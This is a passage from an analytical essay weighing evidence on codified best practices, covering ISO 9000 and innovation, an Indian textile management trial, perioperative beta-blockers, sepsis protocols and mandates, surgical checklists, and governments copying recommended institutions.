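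Roper concludes that studies of ISO 9000 find a positive or insignificant effect on innovation. This is slightly too favourable, since his own table includes the negative Australian result for products. He also lists Benner and Tushman's 2002 study as positive because he reports its increase in exploitative innovation, which Benner and Tushman saw as half of the problem.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Imagine a firm that releases ten new products a year, eight of them improved versions of old ones and two based on technology new to the firm. After certification, it releases eleven improved versions and one product based on new technology. A survey that counts new products would show a 20% rise. A study that sorts them the way Benner and Tushman sorted patents would show half as much exploration.

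Another difference is that most surveys compare firms with one another at one point in time, whereas a patent panel can show how a firm changes after it takes up a practice. Well-run firms may be more likely both to get certified and to innovate, so certified firms could be ahead on average even if each became less adventurous after certification. And where one manager rates both the firm's quality practices and its innovation, a manager who is positive in general will rate both highly.

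Firm size may also explain some of the disagreement. A 20-person workshop that has never recorded its defects could learn a lot from having to start. A large photography company already had plenty of procedures and probably had more to lose by tightening them. The 2024 meta-analysis covers only small and medium-sized firms, so it provides little evidence about a company like Kodak.

How a firm uses the standard seems to matter too. Naveh, Meilich and Marcus (2006) studied 1,150 facilities that had implemented ISO 9000. The keys to gaining from it were continuing to adjust the standard to the facility's circumstances and treating its introduction as an occasion to rethink how the business worked. The sample included only users, so we can't tell from it whether they did better than firms that never used the standard. Benner and Tushman cite a related argument that early adopters choose a programme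 for technical reasons and customise it, while later ones give in to pressure and take a standard version that is less useful to them.

If that is right, organisations forced to adopt a code will gain less from it than the volunteers did, and a regulator who relies on the volunteers' results will expect too much. But defenders of codes can take the argument about poor use too far, because if every failure is blamed on how the firm used the code, no result could count against the code itself. Benner and Tushman complain that when quality programmes failed to deliver, researchers blamed incomplete adoption and never considered that the programme might do harm.

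### A randomised trial in Indian textile plants

A randomised trial avoids the problem that firms usually choose for themselves whether to adopt standard practices. According to the research network J-PAL, researchers in 2008 randomly divided 17 large textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants between them, into two groups. Consultants spent about a month in each experimental plant in both groups, assessing how it was managed and setting up regular measurement of output, efficiency, quality, inventory and energy use. They then spent four more months helping the treatment group put their recommendations into practice. Innovation Growth Lab's trial register lists this group as 14 plants belonging to 11 firms.

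The researchers tracked 38 management practices that plants were supposed to follow, such as recording quality defects by type, monitoring and disposing of old stock, maintaining machines before they broke down, writing down procedures, putting up visual displays and holding daily meetings. These were ordinary factory practices that many of the firms hadn't been using.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* that adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Quality and efficiency improved, and the plants held less inventory. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants. The exact productivity figure is somewhat uncertain, because the sample was only 17 firms and the team's January 2011 working paper put the gain at 11%. The control plants also received consulting, though much less of it (273 hours on average), so the trial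 may well understate the effect of the whole package.

This strongly supports the defenders of codified practice, as does the researchers' explanation of why the firms hadn't acted sooner. The main barrier was a lack of information. Owners who don't know that a practice exists, or don't believe that it pays, won't try it. Competition hadn't driven the badly managed firms out of business, partly because limits on managers' time made it hard for better-run firms to expand.

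### What did the firms keep?

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants eight to nine years after the trial. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that the original experimental plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. In the World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy?*, co-author David McKenzie had earlier put the loss at about 40% of the original gain. He reports that a large gap of 19.7 percentage points remained between treatment and control plants, and that more of the improvement had lasted than the researchers and consultants had predicted. He also reports an estimated long-run rise of 35% in labour productivity.

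The reasons the firms gave for dropping practices suggest decay rather than a sensible decision to get rid of what they didn't need. The most common reason was the arrival of a new plant manager, followed by a shortage of directors' time. A belief that the practice did more harm than good came third. A new manager who never saw the plant before the trial may not know what a practice is for, and not knowing is a poor reason to drop it.

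But the pattern of what plants dropped looks more like selection. They most often gave up visual displays and written procedures that very few had used before the trial, along with practices that needed daily attention from managers. They kept recording defects, controlling old stock and doing preventive maintenance, which were closely tied to the early improvements in quality and inventory. At least ten plants had adopted some of these practices, and none had dropped them.

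Both explanations could be partly true. A busy new manager may keep the practices that obviously reduce defects and drop the rest. That works well for practices with quick, visible results but badly for those that help only rarely. For example, a written procedure for setting up a loom might seem unnecessary until the only person who knows how to do it leaves. To find out whether the plants lost anything useful, researchers would have to restore the dropped practices in some randomly chosen plants and see whether performance improved.

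These firms could drop practices because no auditor was checking. Under ISO 9000 they would have had to keep written procedures or risk losing their certificates. An audit could have stopped a careless new manager from dropping a useful routine, or forced a plant to maintain paperwork that nobody read. We can't tell from the trial which would have happened more often.

In the study, few practices spread from one firm to another, but many spread between plants with the same owner. By the follow-up, the mix of practices in the plants where the consultants had worked correlated at 0.91 with the mix in the same firms' other plants. Managers can apparently copy a good routine from a sister plant easily, while a rival across the city may never hear of it. A published code could help practices spread between firms.

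The trial is weaker evidence on Benner and Tushman's concern, because it measured how well the firms ran an established business and didn't count attempts to develop new technology. The treated firms were more likely to hire consultants on their own afterwards, and they developed better marketing practices, which the original programme hadn't covered. So standard routines didn't put these managers off looking for further improvements, though weaving cotton more efficiently is very different from replacing film with digital sensors.

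### Keeping routine away from research

Benner and Tushman are less critical of process management than their patent study might suggest. In *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management* (2003), they argued that it improves efficiency when technology and customers are fairly stable, but makes a firm less able to adapt when these change. This fits both bodies of evidence reasonably well. The Indian firms gained by applying standard practices to familiar work, while the photography firms became more attached to their existing knowledge when they needed new knowledge.

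Since markets are always changing to some extent, Benner and Tushman thought most firms would have to do both kinds of work at once. They proposed an "ambidextrous" organisation, which puts exploratory work in separate units and keeps process management out of them. Senior managers connect these units with the rest of the business where each can use what the other has. Like the slow learners in March's model, the separate units keep unusual ideas going until the rest of the organisation can use them.

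Other researchers have suggested that a firm should alternate between periods of efficiency and periods of exploration, expect all its staff to do some of each, or spin off the new business. Benner and Tushman wrote in 2015 that separating the two kinds of work matters most early on, when a new technology is vulnerable to demands for efficiency, and that a firm can combine them later. They also cite studies in which organisations that manage both do better, particularly under uncertainty. These studies can't fully establish that managing both improves performance, because a successful firm has more money to spend on a laboratory that may never make a profit.

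The advice also assumes that managers can tell which work needs protection. That is easier to see with a laboratory studying a new technology than with an ordinary department whose methods are slowly going out of date. Benner warned in Knowledge at Wharton that process management can "bleed into other areas" unless managers actively prevent it. A firm has less freedom to choose where a standard applies when customers or government agencies ask for it. It can keep its own quality programme out of the laboratory, but if a contract requires the whole business to be certified, it would need the customer's agreement to exempt the laboratory.

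## What happens when the recommended practice turns out to be wrong?

Doctors can test a treatment by randomly assigning patients to receive it or go without it, then comparing deaths in the two groups. Since 2000, large trials like this have contradicted several practices that guidelines already recommended, at least two of which probably raised the death rate. Managers can rarely test a standard practice this way on thousands of similar firms.

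### Beta-blockers before surgery

Surgery triggers stress hormones that make the heart beat faster and need more oxygen. Beta-blockers counteract these hormones, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would prevent heart attacks during and after operations. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans reported striking support for this idea in a trial called DECREASE I. The team had stopped the trial early because many more patients seemed to be surviving on the drug. Stopping a trial when the results look good tends to exaggerate the benefit, because the results may look that good partly by chance.

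*Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) describes how US bodies then took up the use of beta-blockers around surgery. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality called it one of the "clear opportunities for safety improvement". The National Quality Forum, which endorses health care standards, put it on a list of 30 safe practices. Two other organisations made it a quality measure, used to score hospitals and doctors. Hospitals are under more pressure to follow a measure than a guideline because a measure can affect their income and reputation.

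A much larger test came nine years after DECREASE I. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (POISE Study Group, 2008) reports on 8,351 patients in 190 hospitals who had artery disease or were at risk of it. About half took the beta-blocker metoprolol, starting two to four hours before surgery and continuing for 30 days, and the rest took a placebo. Fewer patients on the drug had heart attacks (4.2%, against 5.7% on placebo), but more had strokes (1.0% against 0.5%) and more died (3.1% against 2.3%). For every 1,000 similar patients, the drug would prevent about 15 heart attacks and cause about eight deaths and five strokes.

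The drug worked by the trial's main measure, which combined cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal cardiac arrests. Of the patients on metoprolol, 5.8% had one of these, compared with 6.9% on placebo. A hospital that judged the practice only by heart problems would have concluded that it was working.

Hospitals could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. A hospital that started 500 such patients a year on the drug would expect 15 or 16 deaths instead of about 12, a difference within normal yearly variation. The causes of death didn't suggest that a heart drug was responsible either, since the only cause clearly more common on metoprolol was sepsis or infection. The POISE group suggested that the drug may have prevented the fast pulse that alerts doctors to an infection. March's model of a shared code, in which nobody observes reality directly, fits this situation quite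 well.

### Six years to change the guideline

The POISE group also pooled its results with those of earlier trials. One of these, DECREASE I, was an outlier with few deaths, and its researchers had stopped it early because the result was so extreme. When the group excluded it, the remaining trials suggested that beta-blockers raised the risk of death by 29%, with a margin of error from 2% to 62%. The group asked guideline writers to reconsider.

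Esposito and colleagues note that both the European and the American guidelines continued for some time to recommend β blockers during surgery, and that the European guideline gave them its strongest rating. Poldermans had chaired the committee that wrote the European guideline, according to The BMJ's *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*.

Scrutiny of his research began at the end of 2011, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014). In 2012 his former employer, Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, published the final report of an investigation that found several instances of scientific misconduct in the DECREASE research. The investigation was limited to the previous ten years, so it did not cover DECREASE I. In 2014 the European society advised against starting beta-blockers before low- and intermediate-risk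 surgery.

The correction came six years after POISE was published. Cole and Francis, two researchers at Imperial College London, blamed part of the delay on procedure and wanted guideline experts to be able to amend guidelines quickly. The misconduct probably made the original mistake more likely, but it can't explain why the guideline stayed in place after POISE. That trial was more than 30 times the size of many that guidelines rely on, and it had pointed to the outlier in 2008.

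The 2001 trial behind the best-known sepsis protocol had 263 patients. Later DECREASE trials kept producing results in the drug's favour, which gave the committee evidence to weigh against POISE.

Some cardiologists objected that POISE gave too much of the drug too suddenly. Its patients took 100 mg before the operation, another 100 mg within six hours after it, and then 200 mg a day. A smaller dose, started weeks earlier and raised slowly, might protect the heart without causing strokes. But the main evidence for that approach came from the DECREASE trials. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a systematic review, concluded that without those trials there was too little data on starting the drug two or more days before surgery. There may be a safe way to use the drugs, and doctors might know by now if guidelines hadn't treated the question as settled.

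This kind of mistake can happen without fraud. Esposito and colleagues describe a case in which a trial in surgical intensive care found that tightly controlling blood sugar with insulin saved lives. Tight control became a quality measure for surgical patients, and doctors began to use it in other intensive care units. In 2009 a larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, which included both surgical and other intensive care patients, found that tight control increased deaths. The American College of Physicians advised against it two years later.

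### How many people did the beta-blocker guideline harm?

The BMJ reported an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK, made by a group at Imperial College that included Francis. The group had pooled the trials it considered trustworthy and calculated that patients who didn't start the drug had a 21% lower risk of death. It applied this percentage to the roughly 47,000 deaths each year within 30 days of intermediate- and high-risk operations.

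The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that all those patients' doctors started a beta-blocker on the guideline's advice. The pooled estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from a 1% to a 37% lower risk, so the upper limit itself could be anywhere from about 500 to about 17,500 deaths a year.

Cole and Francis later put the possible death toll in Europe at 800,000. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les bêtabloquants en préopératoire font encore polémique* reports that the European Heart Journal withdrew their article less than 48 hours after publishing it online, and that the journal's editor said an editorial committee had to review it. The withdrawal doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but estimating deaths for a whole continent magnifies the same uncertainties.

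Later research mostly supports the finding of harm. A year after surgery, POISE patients who had taken metoprolol were still more likely to have died or had a stroke (Medical Xpress, 2018). *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* (Ziff, Samra et al., 2020) reviewed 23 meta-analyses of beta-blockers in surgery. In non-cardiac surgery, large meta-analyses with a low risk of bias found that deaths increased by between 3% and 31%, while small ones that included the DECREASE trials found fewer deaths.

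Other studies point the opposite way. *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery* (Herrera Hernández, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) combined 28 studies of more than 1.3 million patients and found 38% fewer deaths among those on beta-blockers, but the result was inconclusive because the margin of error ran from 62% fewer to 1% more. The review mixed randomised trials with observational studies, and the results disagreed so much that the average means little. It still found more strokes among patients on beta-blockers.

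The most favourable figures come from Sweden, in *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* (Ahl, Mohammad Ismail and colleagues, 2021), which followed 134,915 patients who had surgery for a broken hip. Within 30 days, 3.7% of beta-blocker users had died, compared with 10.0% of other patients, although the users were older and had more heart disease. Most of these users were presumably on long-term treatment, whereas POISE tested starting the drug just before an operation. The study looked at prescriptions in the year before surgery and the year after. If patients who collected a prescription only after surgery were counted as users, the comparison is biased in the drug's favour, because patients who died in the first month had little chance to collect one.

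High-risk patients might benefit even if others don't. The Brazilian Society of Cardiology cites an observational study of more than 780,000 patients in which beta-blockers were associated with fewer deaths among high-risk patients but not among low-risk ones, whom they may have harmed. POISE found no such difference, but it was too small to detect a modest one. There is fairly good evidence that starting a beta-blocker on the day of surgery does more harm than good, but most of it comes from one trial, and it doesn't support any precise death toll.

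### Early goal-directed therapy for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. In its most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after the patient receives fluids. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published a trial of early goal-directed therapy, a treatment protocol, in 263 patients at one emergency department in Detroit.

The protocol covered the first six hours of treatment. Mansoor, Ghassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department*, set out its steps:

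- Staff gave fluids until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reached 8–12 mmHg, which they measured through a catheter.
- If blood pressure was still too low, they gave drugs to raise it to an average of at least 65 mmHg.
- If the oxygen saturation of blood returning to the heart stayed below 70%, they transfused red blood cells, and then gave a drug to make the heart pump harder if that wasn't enough.

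Of the patients treated this way, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those who received standard care. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Kamath, Hammad Altaq and Abdo, 2023) reports that hospitals quickly adopted the protocol as standard care. In 2004 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort by medical societies, included it in its guidelines.

Three large trials later retested the protocol. *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* (Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues, 2015) compares them with the original trial. The table gives death rates at 60 or 90 days, so the Detroit figures are higher than the in-hospital rates.

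| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, 2001 | 263 | 44.3% (60 days) | 56.9% (60 days) |
| ProCESS, United States | 1,341 | 21.0% (60 days) | 18.9% (60 days) |
| ARISE, mainly Australia and New Zealand | 1,591 | 18.6% (90 days) | 18.8% (90 days) |
| ProMISe, England | 1,251 | 29.5% (90 days) | 29.2% (90 days) |

None of the three later trials found a significant difference. ProCESS also had a third group, treated under a simpler protocol without continuous monitoring through a catheter, and 18.2% of those patients died. The trials were designed to detect a reduction of six to eight percentage points, so they can't rule out a small benefit, but they do rule out one close to the size of the benefit in Detroit.

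The protocol also had drawbacks. In ProMISe, patients on the protocol spent longer in intensive care and had worse organ failure scores after six hours. Across the three trials, patients on the protocol were about twice as likely to receive a blood transfusion. Catheters of this kind cause complications such as infection or a collapsed lung in more than 15% of patients, according to Gupta and colleagues.

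### Had the protocol already done its job?

At 60 days, 56.9% of the Detroit patients on standard care had died, compared with 18.9% of those on usual care in ProCESS. Some of this gap reflects differences between the patients. The Detroit hospital served a poor community, and its patients had higher levels of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. But usual care had also improved. In ARISE, patients on usual care typically received antibiotics 67 minutes after arriving, slightly sooner than those on the protocol.

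Levy (2014), in *Early goal-directed therapy*, gives the protocol much of the credit for this improvement. Patients had already received large amounts of fluid before they entered ProCESS and ARISE, and Levy attributes this and the rapid use of antibiotics to the Detroit trial and the campaign's guidelines. In his view, usual care had come to resemble the published protocols, so hospitals might no longer need to mandate them. Levy helped write those guidelines, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his argument is reasonable. A trial in 2014 can show only what the protocol adds to the care of that time, not whether hospitals were wrong to adopt it ten years earlier.

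The Australasian results complicate his account. Gupta and colleagues report that hospitals in Australia and New Zealand didn't typically use goal-directed protocols and gave less fluid than the guidelines advised. Yet their patients on usual care did about as well as any in the three trials. The comparison is rough because these patients were less severely ill on average. Their doctors could also have learned from the Detroit trial that speed matters without adopting the rest of its protocol. Even so, the results suggest that a health system could improve its sepsis care without making the full protocol standard.

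The protocol bundled early treatment, fluids, transfusions and catheter readings, so the Detroit trial couldn't show which of them saved lives. For about a decade, the guidelines recommended the useful and useless parts with much the same confidence.

### What did the US reporting measure achieve?

In October 2015, the federal agency that runs Medicare began requiring US hospitals to report how well they followed a sepsis bundle called SEP-1. Kamath and colleagues explain that the agency had dropped invasive monitoring from the bundle before the requirement took effect because of the three later trials.

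The remaining bundle was still quite prescriptive. Within three hours, staff had to measure lactate, take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. They also had to give patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, about two litres for a 70 kg person. Critics worried that the bundle would lead to unnecessary antibiotics and too much fluid, and that doctors looking for sepsis would overlook other serious illnesses.

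Such a measure is hard to evaluate because it changes who receives the diagnosis. If a hospital has 100 severe cases and 30 of those patients die, the death rate is 30%. If staff also start to recognise 50 milder cases, and two of those patients die, the rate falls to about 21% without anyone receiving better treatment.

*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using fixed clinical criteria instead of hospitals' own diagnoses. It covered 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals between 2013 and 2017. Lactate testing rose after the SEP-1 measure began. Antibiotic use was already rising, and SEP-1 made no clear difference to it. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after it.

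Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospices rose by about the same amount. An evaluation that counted only hospital deaths would have shown an improvement. The study's estimate was also imprecise. After adjustment for differences between patients, it was compatible with anything from a 30% fall to a 29% rise in the odds of death.

A 2022 study by Townsend and colleagues was more favourable. Kamath and colleagues report that it matched 112,870 Medicare patients whose care complied with SEP-1 to the same number whose care didn't, and found 30-day mortality almost 5% lower with compliance. But doctors can comply more easily when a patient obviously has sepsis. Someone with confusing symptoms may get antibiotics late and also be more likely to die for other reasons. Matching can't remove such differences if nobody recorded them. The two studies also measured different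 effects. Patients could do better when they receive the bundle even if the reporting requirement did little to increase the number who received it in time.

### New York's mandate

New York State had begun earlier, in 2013, to require hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating sepsis and to report their results to the state. Hospitals wrote their own protocols within the state's requirements, so the mandate was partly a management-based rule.

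*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn et al., 2019) compared about a million admissions in New York, which mandated sepsis protocols, and four states that did not. The share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjusting for earlier trends and differences between patients, the study estimated that New York's death rate ended up 3.2 percentage points lower than it would have been without the mandate, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 5.4 points.

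This is the best evidence here that a compulsory code saved lives, but more than half of the estimated effect comes from statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, death rates fell by 4.3 percentage points in New York and 2.9 elsewhere, a difference of 1.4. The study also relied on hospitals' discharge records, so some of New York's improvement could reflect hospitals diagnosing milder cases.

New York also started with a higher death rate than the other states. Kamath and colleagues suggest that poor care before the mandate and an extensive education campaign alongside it may explain some of the improvement, and they doubt that other states could count on the same result. This resembles the pattern in Bordeaux, where standard advice helped most on the worst land. In New York's data, delays in completing the bundle were associated with more deaths, and late antibiotics rather than late fluids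 accounted for the link. In 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign weakened its recommendation on the amount of fluid.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff read aloud at three points in an operation. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and they count the instruments before the patient leaves the room. The surgeon still chooses how to operate.

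*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes the checklist's introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the same months could have contributed.

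Ontario then introduced checklists across the province and required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

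Perhaps the checklist adds little where surgery is already fairly safe. Ontario's results are also compatible with a modest benefit, a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death. A third possibility is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. The eight hospitals in the first study had trained their staff and sent observers into operating theatres, whereas Ontario relied on hospitals' own reports, which showed nearly complete use. If box-ticking explains the difference, the mandate failed to spread the part of the practice that worked.

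### Who is left to compare with?

To show that beta-blockers were harmful, POISE needed thousands of patients who weren't already due to receive them. It excluded anyone who was taking a beta-blocker or whose doctor planned to start one. If doctors had planned to give the drug to 90% of otherwise eligible patients, POISE would have had to screen about 83,500 patients to enroll its 8,351. The patients left might also have been unusual, for instance because their doctors thought the drug unsafe for them, so the results might not have applied to anyone else.

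The sepsis trials needed doctors who did not have to follow the recommended protocol, just as testing the favoured treatment against treatment B needed clinics that went on using B. ARISE could compare the protocol with other care because most Australasian hospitals had never adopted it. ProCESS took place in the United States while the guidelines still recommended the protocol, but doctors there remained free to treat patients in other ways.

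A quality measure makes such a group harder to keep. If a hospital is scored on the share of patients who receive a treatment, randomly withholding it from half of them for a trial will give the hospital a score of about 50%, unless the measure exempts trial patients. Doctors may also find it hard to tell an ethics committee that they are unsure about a treatment their employer calls a safe practice. The number of trials that quality measures have prevented is unknown. The safest remedy is to wait for better evidence before turning a guideline into a measure, as Esposito and colleagues recommend. They cite an analysis of American heart guidelines in which the strongest recommendations were most likely to change if they did not rest on several randomised trials.

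Waiting can also harm patients. If Kahn and colleagues are right about New York, a similar rule might have saved about 32 of every 1,000 sepsis patients in the states without one. But an agency can introduce a rule and test it at the same time. SEP-1 began nationwide at once, so Rhee and colleagues had to compare hospitals with their own past. The agency could instead have started hospitals in a random order over two years. All of them would still have ended up under the same measure, and researchers could have compared those already reporting with those not yet reporting.

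## Do governments perform better when they copy recommended institutions?

Researchers can't randomly assign court systems to countries, so most of the evidence on governments that copy recommended institutions comes from case studies, which are weaker evidence than medical trials. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes several governments that adopted modern laws, agencies and buildings while their services stayed much the same.

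They call this isomorphic mimicry. Some harmless animals survive because they look like dangerous ones. *Building State Capability*, a 2017 book by the same three authors, gives the example of the scarlet kingsnake, which has the same coloured bands as the venomous coral snake. Similarly, a ministry that copies the organisation chart of a Danish ministry may receive the money and respect due to a working ministry without doing the work.

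The idea comes partly from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who in 1983 tried to explain why organisations in the same field become similar. *Building State Capability* summarises the three pressures they identified. Under coercive pressure, an outside body makes an organisation adopt a form, as when a lender won't pay until a country passes a certain law. Under normative pressure, the organisation adopts a form because its field accepts it as best practice. Under mimetic pressure, it copies what others do. An organisation can give in to any of these pressures without knowing whether the form works, so a practice's popularity among governments is poor evidence that it works.

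### Why would a funder pay for appearances?

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, start their explanation with funders. Since the 1980s, many lenders and donors have tied their money to government reform. They want commitments in advance, and they soon need evidence to justify their spending. A funder in Washington can easily check whether a parliament has passed a law on competitive bidding for government contracts, but checking whether schools now pay less for textbooks is much harder, so the funder pays for the law.

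Governments have sensible reasons to adopt recommended reforms. A finance ministry that accepts one keeps its funding and gains standing abroad, and the minister's career may benefit. Trying an unfamiliar method is risky and brings none of these rewards, even if the method might suit the country better. The officials who would run the tenders seldom have a say, so they have little reason to make the law work or to suggest an alternative. Andrews and colleagues call the result a capability trap, in which a government keeps adopting reforms and receiving money for them without getting better at its job.

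On this account, the trouble starts because outsiders judge by what they can see, as when a donor reads a procurement law or a regulator reads an AI developer's safety framework. Paying for results should therefore help. Under Cash on Delivery aid, a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses its own method, and the donor pays once a third party has confirmed the result. Like a performance-based rule, this works only if someone can measure the result.

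### What happened in four countries

After its civil war, Mozambique rebuilt its system for managing public money. By the donors' standard assessment, only South Africa and Mauritius had a stronger system in Africa. But Pritchett and colleagues report that the country averaged a B for the laws and procedures it had adopted and a C for how officials put them into practice. Officials in the ministries said the system demanded management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed. Even so, money was moving through the government more efficiently than ever. Given that it was recovering from a civil war, Mozambique may have gained a good deal from copying, even with a C in practice.

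In India, a 1996 survey of rural schools in selected states found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government began a national programme that paid for buildings, hiring and teacher training, drawing on advice from experts around the world. Researchers who went back in 2008 found more children enrolled and many schools in better condition, but their very preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%. Hiring can still put more teachers in class when the absence rate stays the same. If a district went from 100 teachers to 130, the number in class on a typical day would rise from 52 to about 68. But separate nationwide tests found no systematic gains in basic reading and mathematics.

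The other two cases are harder to defend. Donors paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse and jail in the Solomon Islands after the violence of the early 2000s. The courts used the new building twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates visited infrequently. Uganda's anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100 in one rating, according to *Building State Capability*, but the country had the widest gap between law and practice.

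The cases don't establish Andrews and colleagues' claim that governments in this position "pretend to reform". A minister who wants a better budget system but has too few accountants will produce the same gap between law and practice as a minister who only wants the next loan. The first needs more help, while the second needs a stricter funder.

Pritchett and colleagues also tried to measure how slowly states improve. They scaled an index of government effectiveness so that Somalia scored 1 and Singapore scored 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years of independence, so it had gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. At that rate it would need another 300 years to gain the remaining 7.5 points. When they averaged three such measures, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years.

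These figures are sensitive to small differences in score. By the same method, a country that scored 1.1 after 60 years would need 5,340 years, and one that scored 1.2 would need 2,640, though an index of this kind can hardly measure such a small difference. The calculation also doesn't compare countries that copied a lot with countries that copied little, so it leaves open the possibility that the many states still weak after decades of reform might have been weaker without it.

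### Starting from the problem

Andrews and colleagues propose an alternative with four principles, called problem-driven iterative adaptation. They illustrate it with an imaginary country where textbooks cost 30% more than in neighbouring countries and have arrived a month late two years running. The standard advice would be to pass a competitive bidding law.

Their first principle is to begin with a problem that local people have identified, and to keep asking why it happens. In the example, the education ministry is slow to specify what it needs and the finance ministry is slow to authorise bidding. There is also only one supplier in the country, and the law forbids buying from abroad, so a bidding law would achieve little.

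The second principle is that people in authority should allow staff to experiment and depart from normal procedure. Useful departures are called "positive deviance", a term from research on nutrition in Vietnam. Some children in very poor villages were relatively healthy because their parents ignored local custom, for instance by giving them several small meals a day and adding sweet-potato greens to their rice.

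Third, staff should learn as they go. They might record textbook deliveries in a few districts for a month and change their methods whenever they find a better source of information. Fourth, the reform should involve the people who have to carry it out, such as school principals and district officers, as well as politicians powerful enough to protect the supplier. In the end, the government might keep its single supplier but issue contracts earlier and have local communities inspect deliveries.

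An outsider would find it hard to tell this solution from corruption. A minister whose cousin owned the printing firm would also want to keep the single supplier, and could call this adapting to local conditions. A bidding law prevents some theft as well as some sensible arrangements, so funders may have good reason to ask for one.

The approach initially had little evidence behind it. Andrews and colleagues offered it in 2012 as a set of principles they still intended to try out, and five years later *Building State Capability* still called it a "new hypothesis". Development workers did recognise the problem it addresses. In *Confronting capability traps*, a response to an earlier paper by the same authors, the consultant Curtain (2011) agreed with the diagnosis, as did several readers who worked in the field. But their recognition of the problem doesn't establish what causes it or whether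 the approach would solve it.

The approach is also hard to test, because its proponents insist that it isn't a fixed programme and want the method to change along the way. A funder could still randomly assign district offices to this approach or a standard reform, let the first group change their methods freely, and compare what the textbooks cost and when they arrived. The funder would have to judge the offices by those results, because if it counted workshops and problem diagrams instead, offices could copy the outward form of problem-driven adaptation as easily as that of any other reform.

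### Could a faithful copy do harm?

So far the complaint has been that governments don't really carry out the reforms they copy. In *Second-Best Institutions*, the economist Dani Rodrik (2008) argues that reforms can cause problems even when governments do carry them out, because developing countries usually have several defects at once, and correcting one according to the textbook can make another worse. The best institution for such a country may therefore differ from the one that works best elsewhere.

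One of his examples is about contracts. Fewer than 10% of Ghanaian firms said they would go to court over a dispute with a supplier or client. Instead, they built long-term relationships with trading partners, inspected goods before paying, and renegotiated when something went wrong. Fafchamps (1996), in *The Enforcement of Commercial Contracts in Ghana*, had found that firms kept their word mainly to preserve relationships based on trust, and that creditors collected debts mostly by harassment.

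Weak courts may not be what holds African economies back. Firms in Vietnam also had little confidence in their courts and dealt with one another in much the same way, but the economy grew by 8% a year. Rodrik admits that he doesn't know why these relationships supported so much more business in Vietnam. The comparison can't rule out that African economies would grow faster with better courts, which are usually recommended because enforcing contracts and property rights encourages investment and trade between strangers (Stephenson 2007).

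Better courts could even weaken the relationships that firms already rely on. Suppose a supplier can gain 100 by cheating a regular customer, but would then lose that customer's future business, worth 150, so it stays honest. Now suppose the courts improve enough for some other firms to start trading with strangers. The supplier can replace the lost customer with new business worth 80, so cheating costs only 70 and still brings in 100. The threat of losing a customer's business no longer deters cheating, and that threat was the main protection for customers who don't trust the courts.

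Rodrik suggests that it may be better to spread information about firms' reputations first, or to aim early court reforms at new and foreign firms, which have no relationships to fall back on. The Ghanaian evidence supports the first idea, since Fafchamps found that firms' reach was limited because reputations had no way to spread. But the harm from better courts is a theoretical possibility, and Rodrik gives no example of a country where it happened.

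### The World Bank's league table

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy they made it to do business. LatestLY's *World Bank to Discontinue Doing Business Report* lists regulation, ease of starting a business and infrastructure among the report's subjects.

Rodrik objected that its surveys gave heavy weight to the costs of regulation and none to market failures or the costs of dealing through personal relationships. He also questioned whether easier entry is always better. A firm that tries canning pineapples bears the whole loss if it fails, but if it succeeds, imitators soon compete away its profits. Some barriers to entry might therefore encourage firms to try something new. The clinics that gain little from testing treatment B have the same problem.

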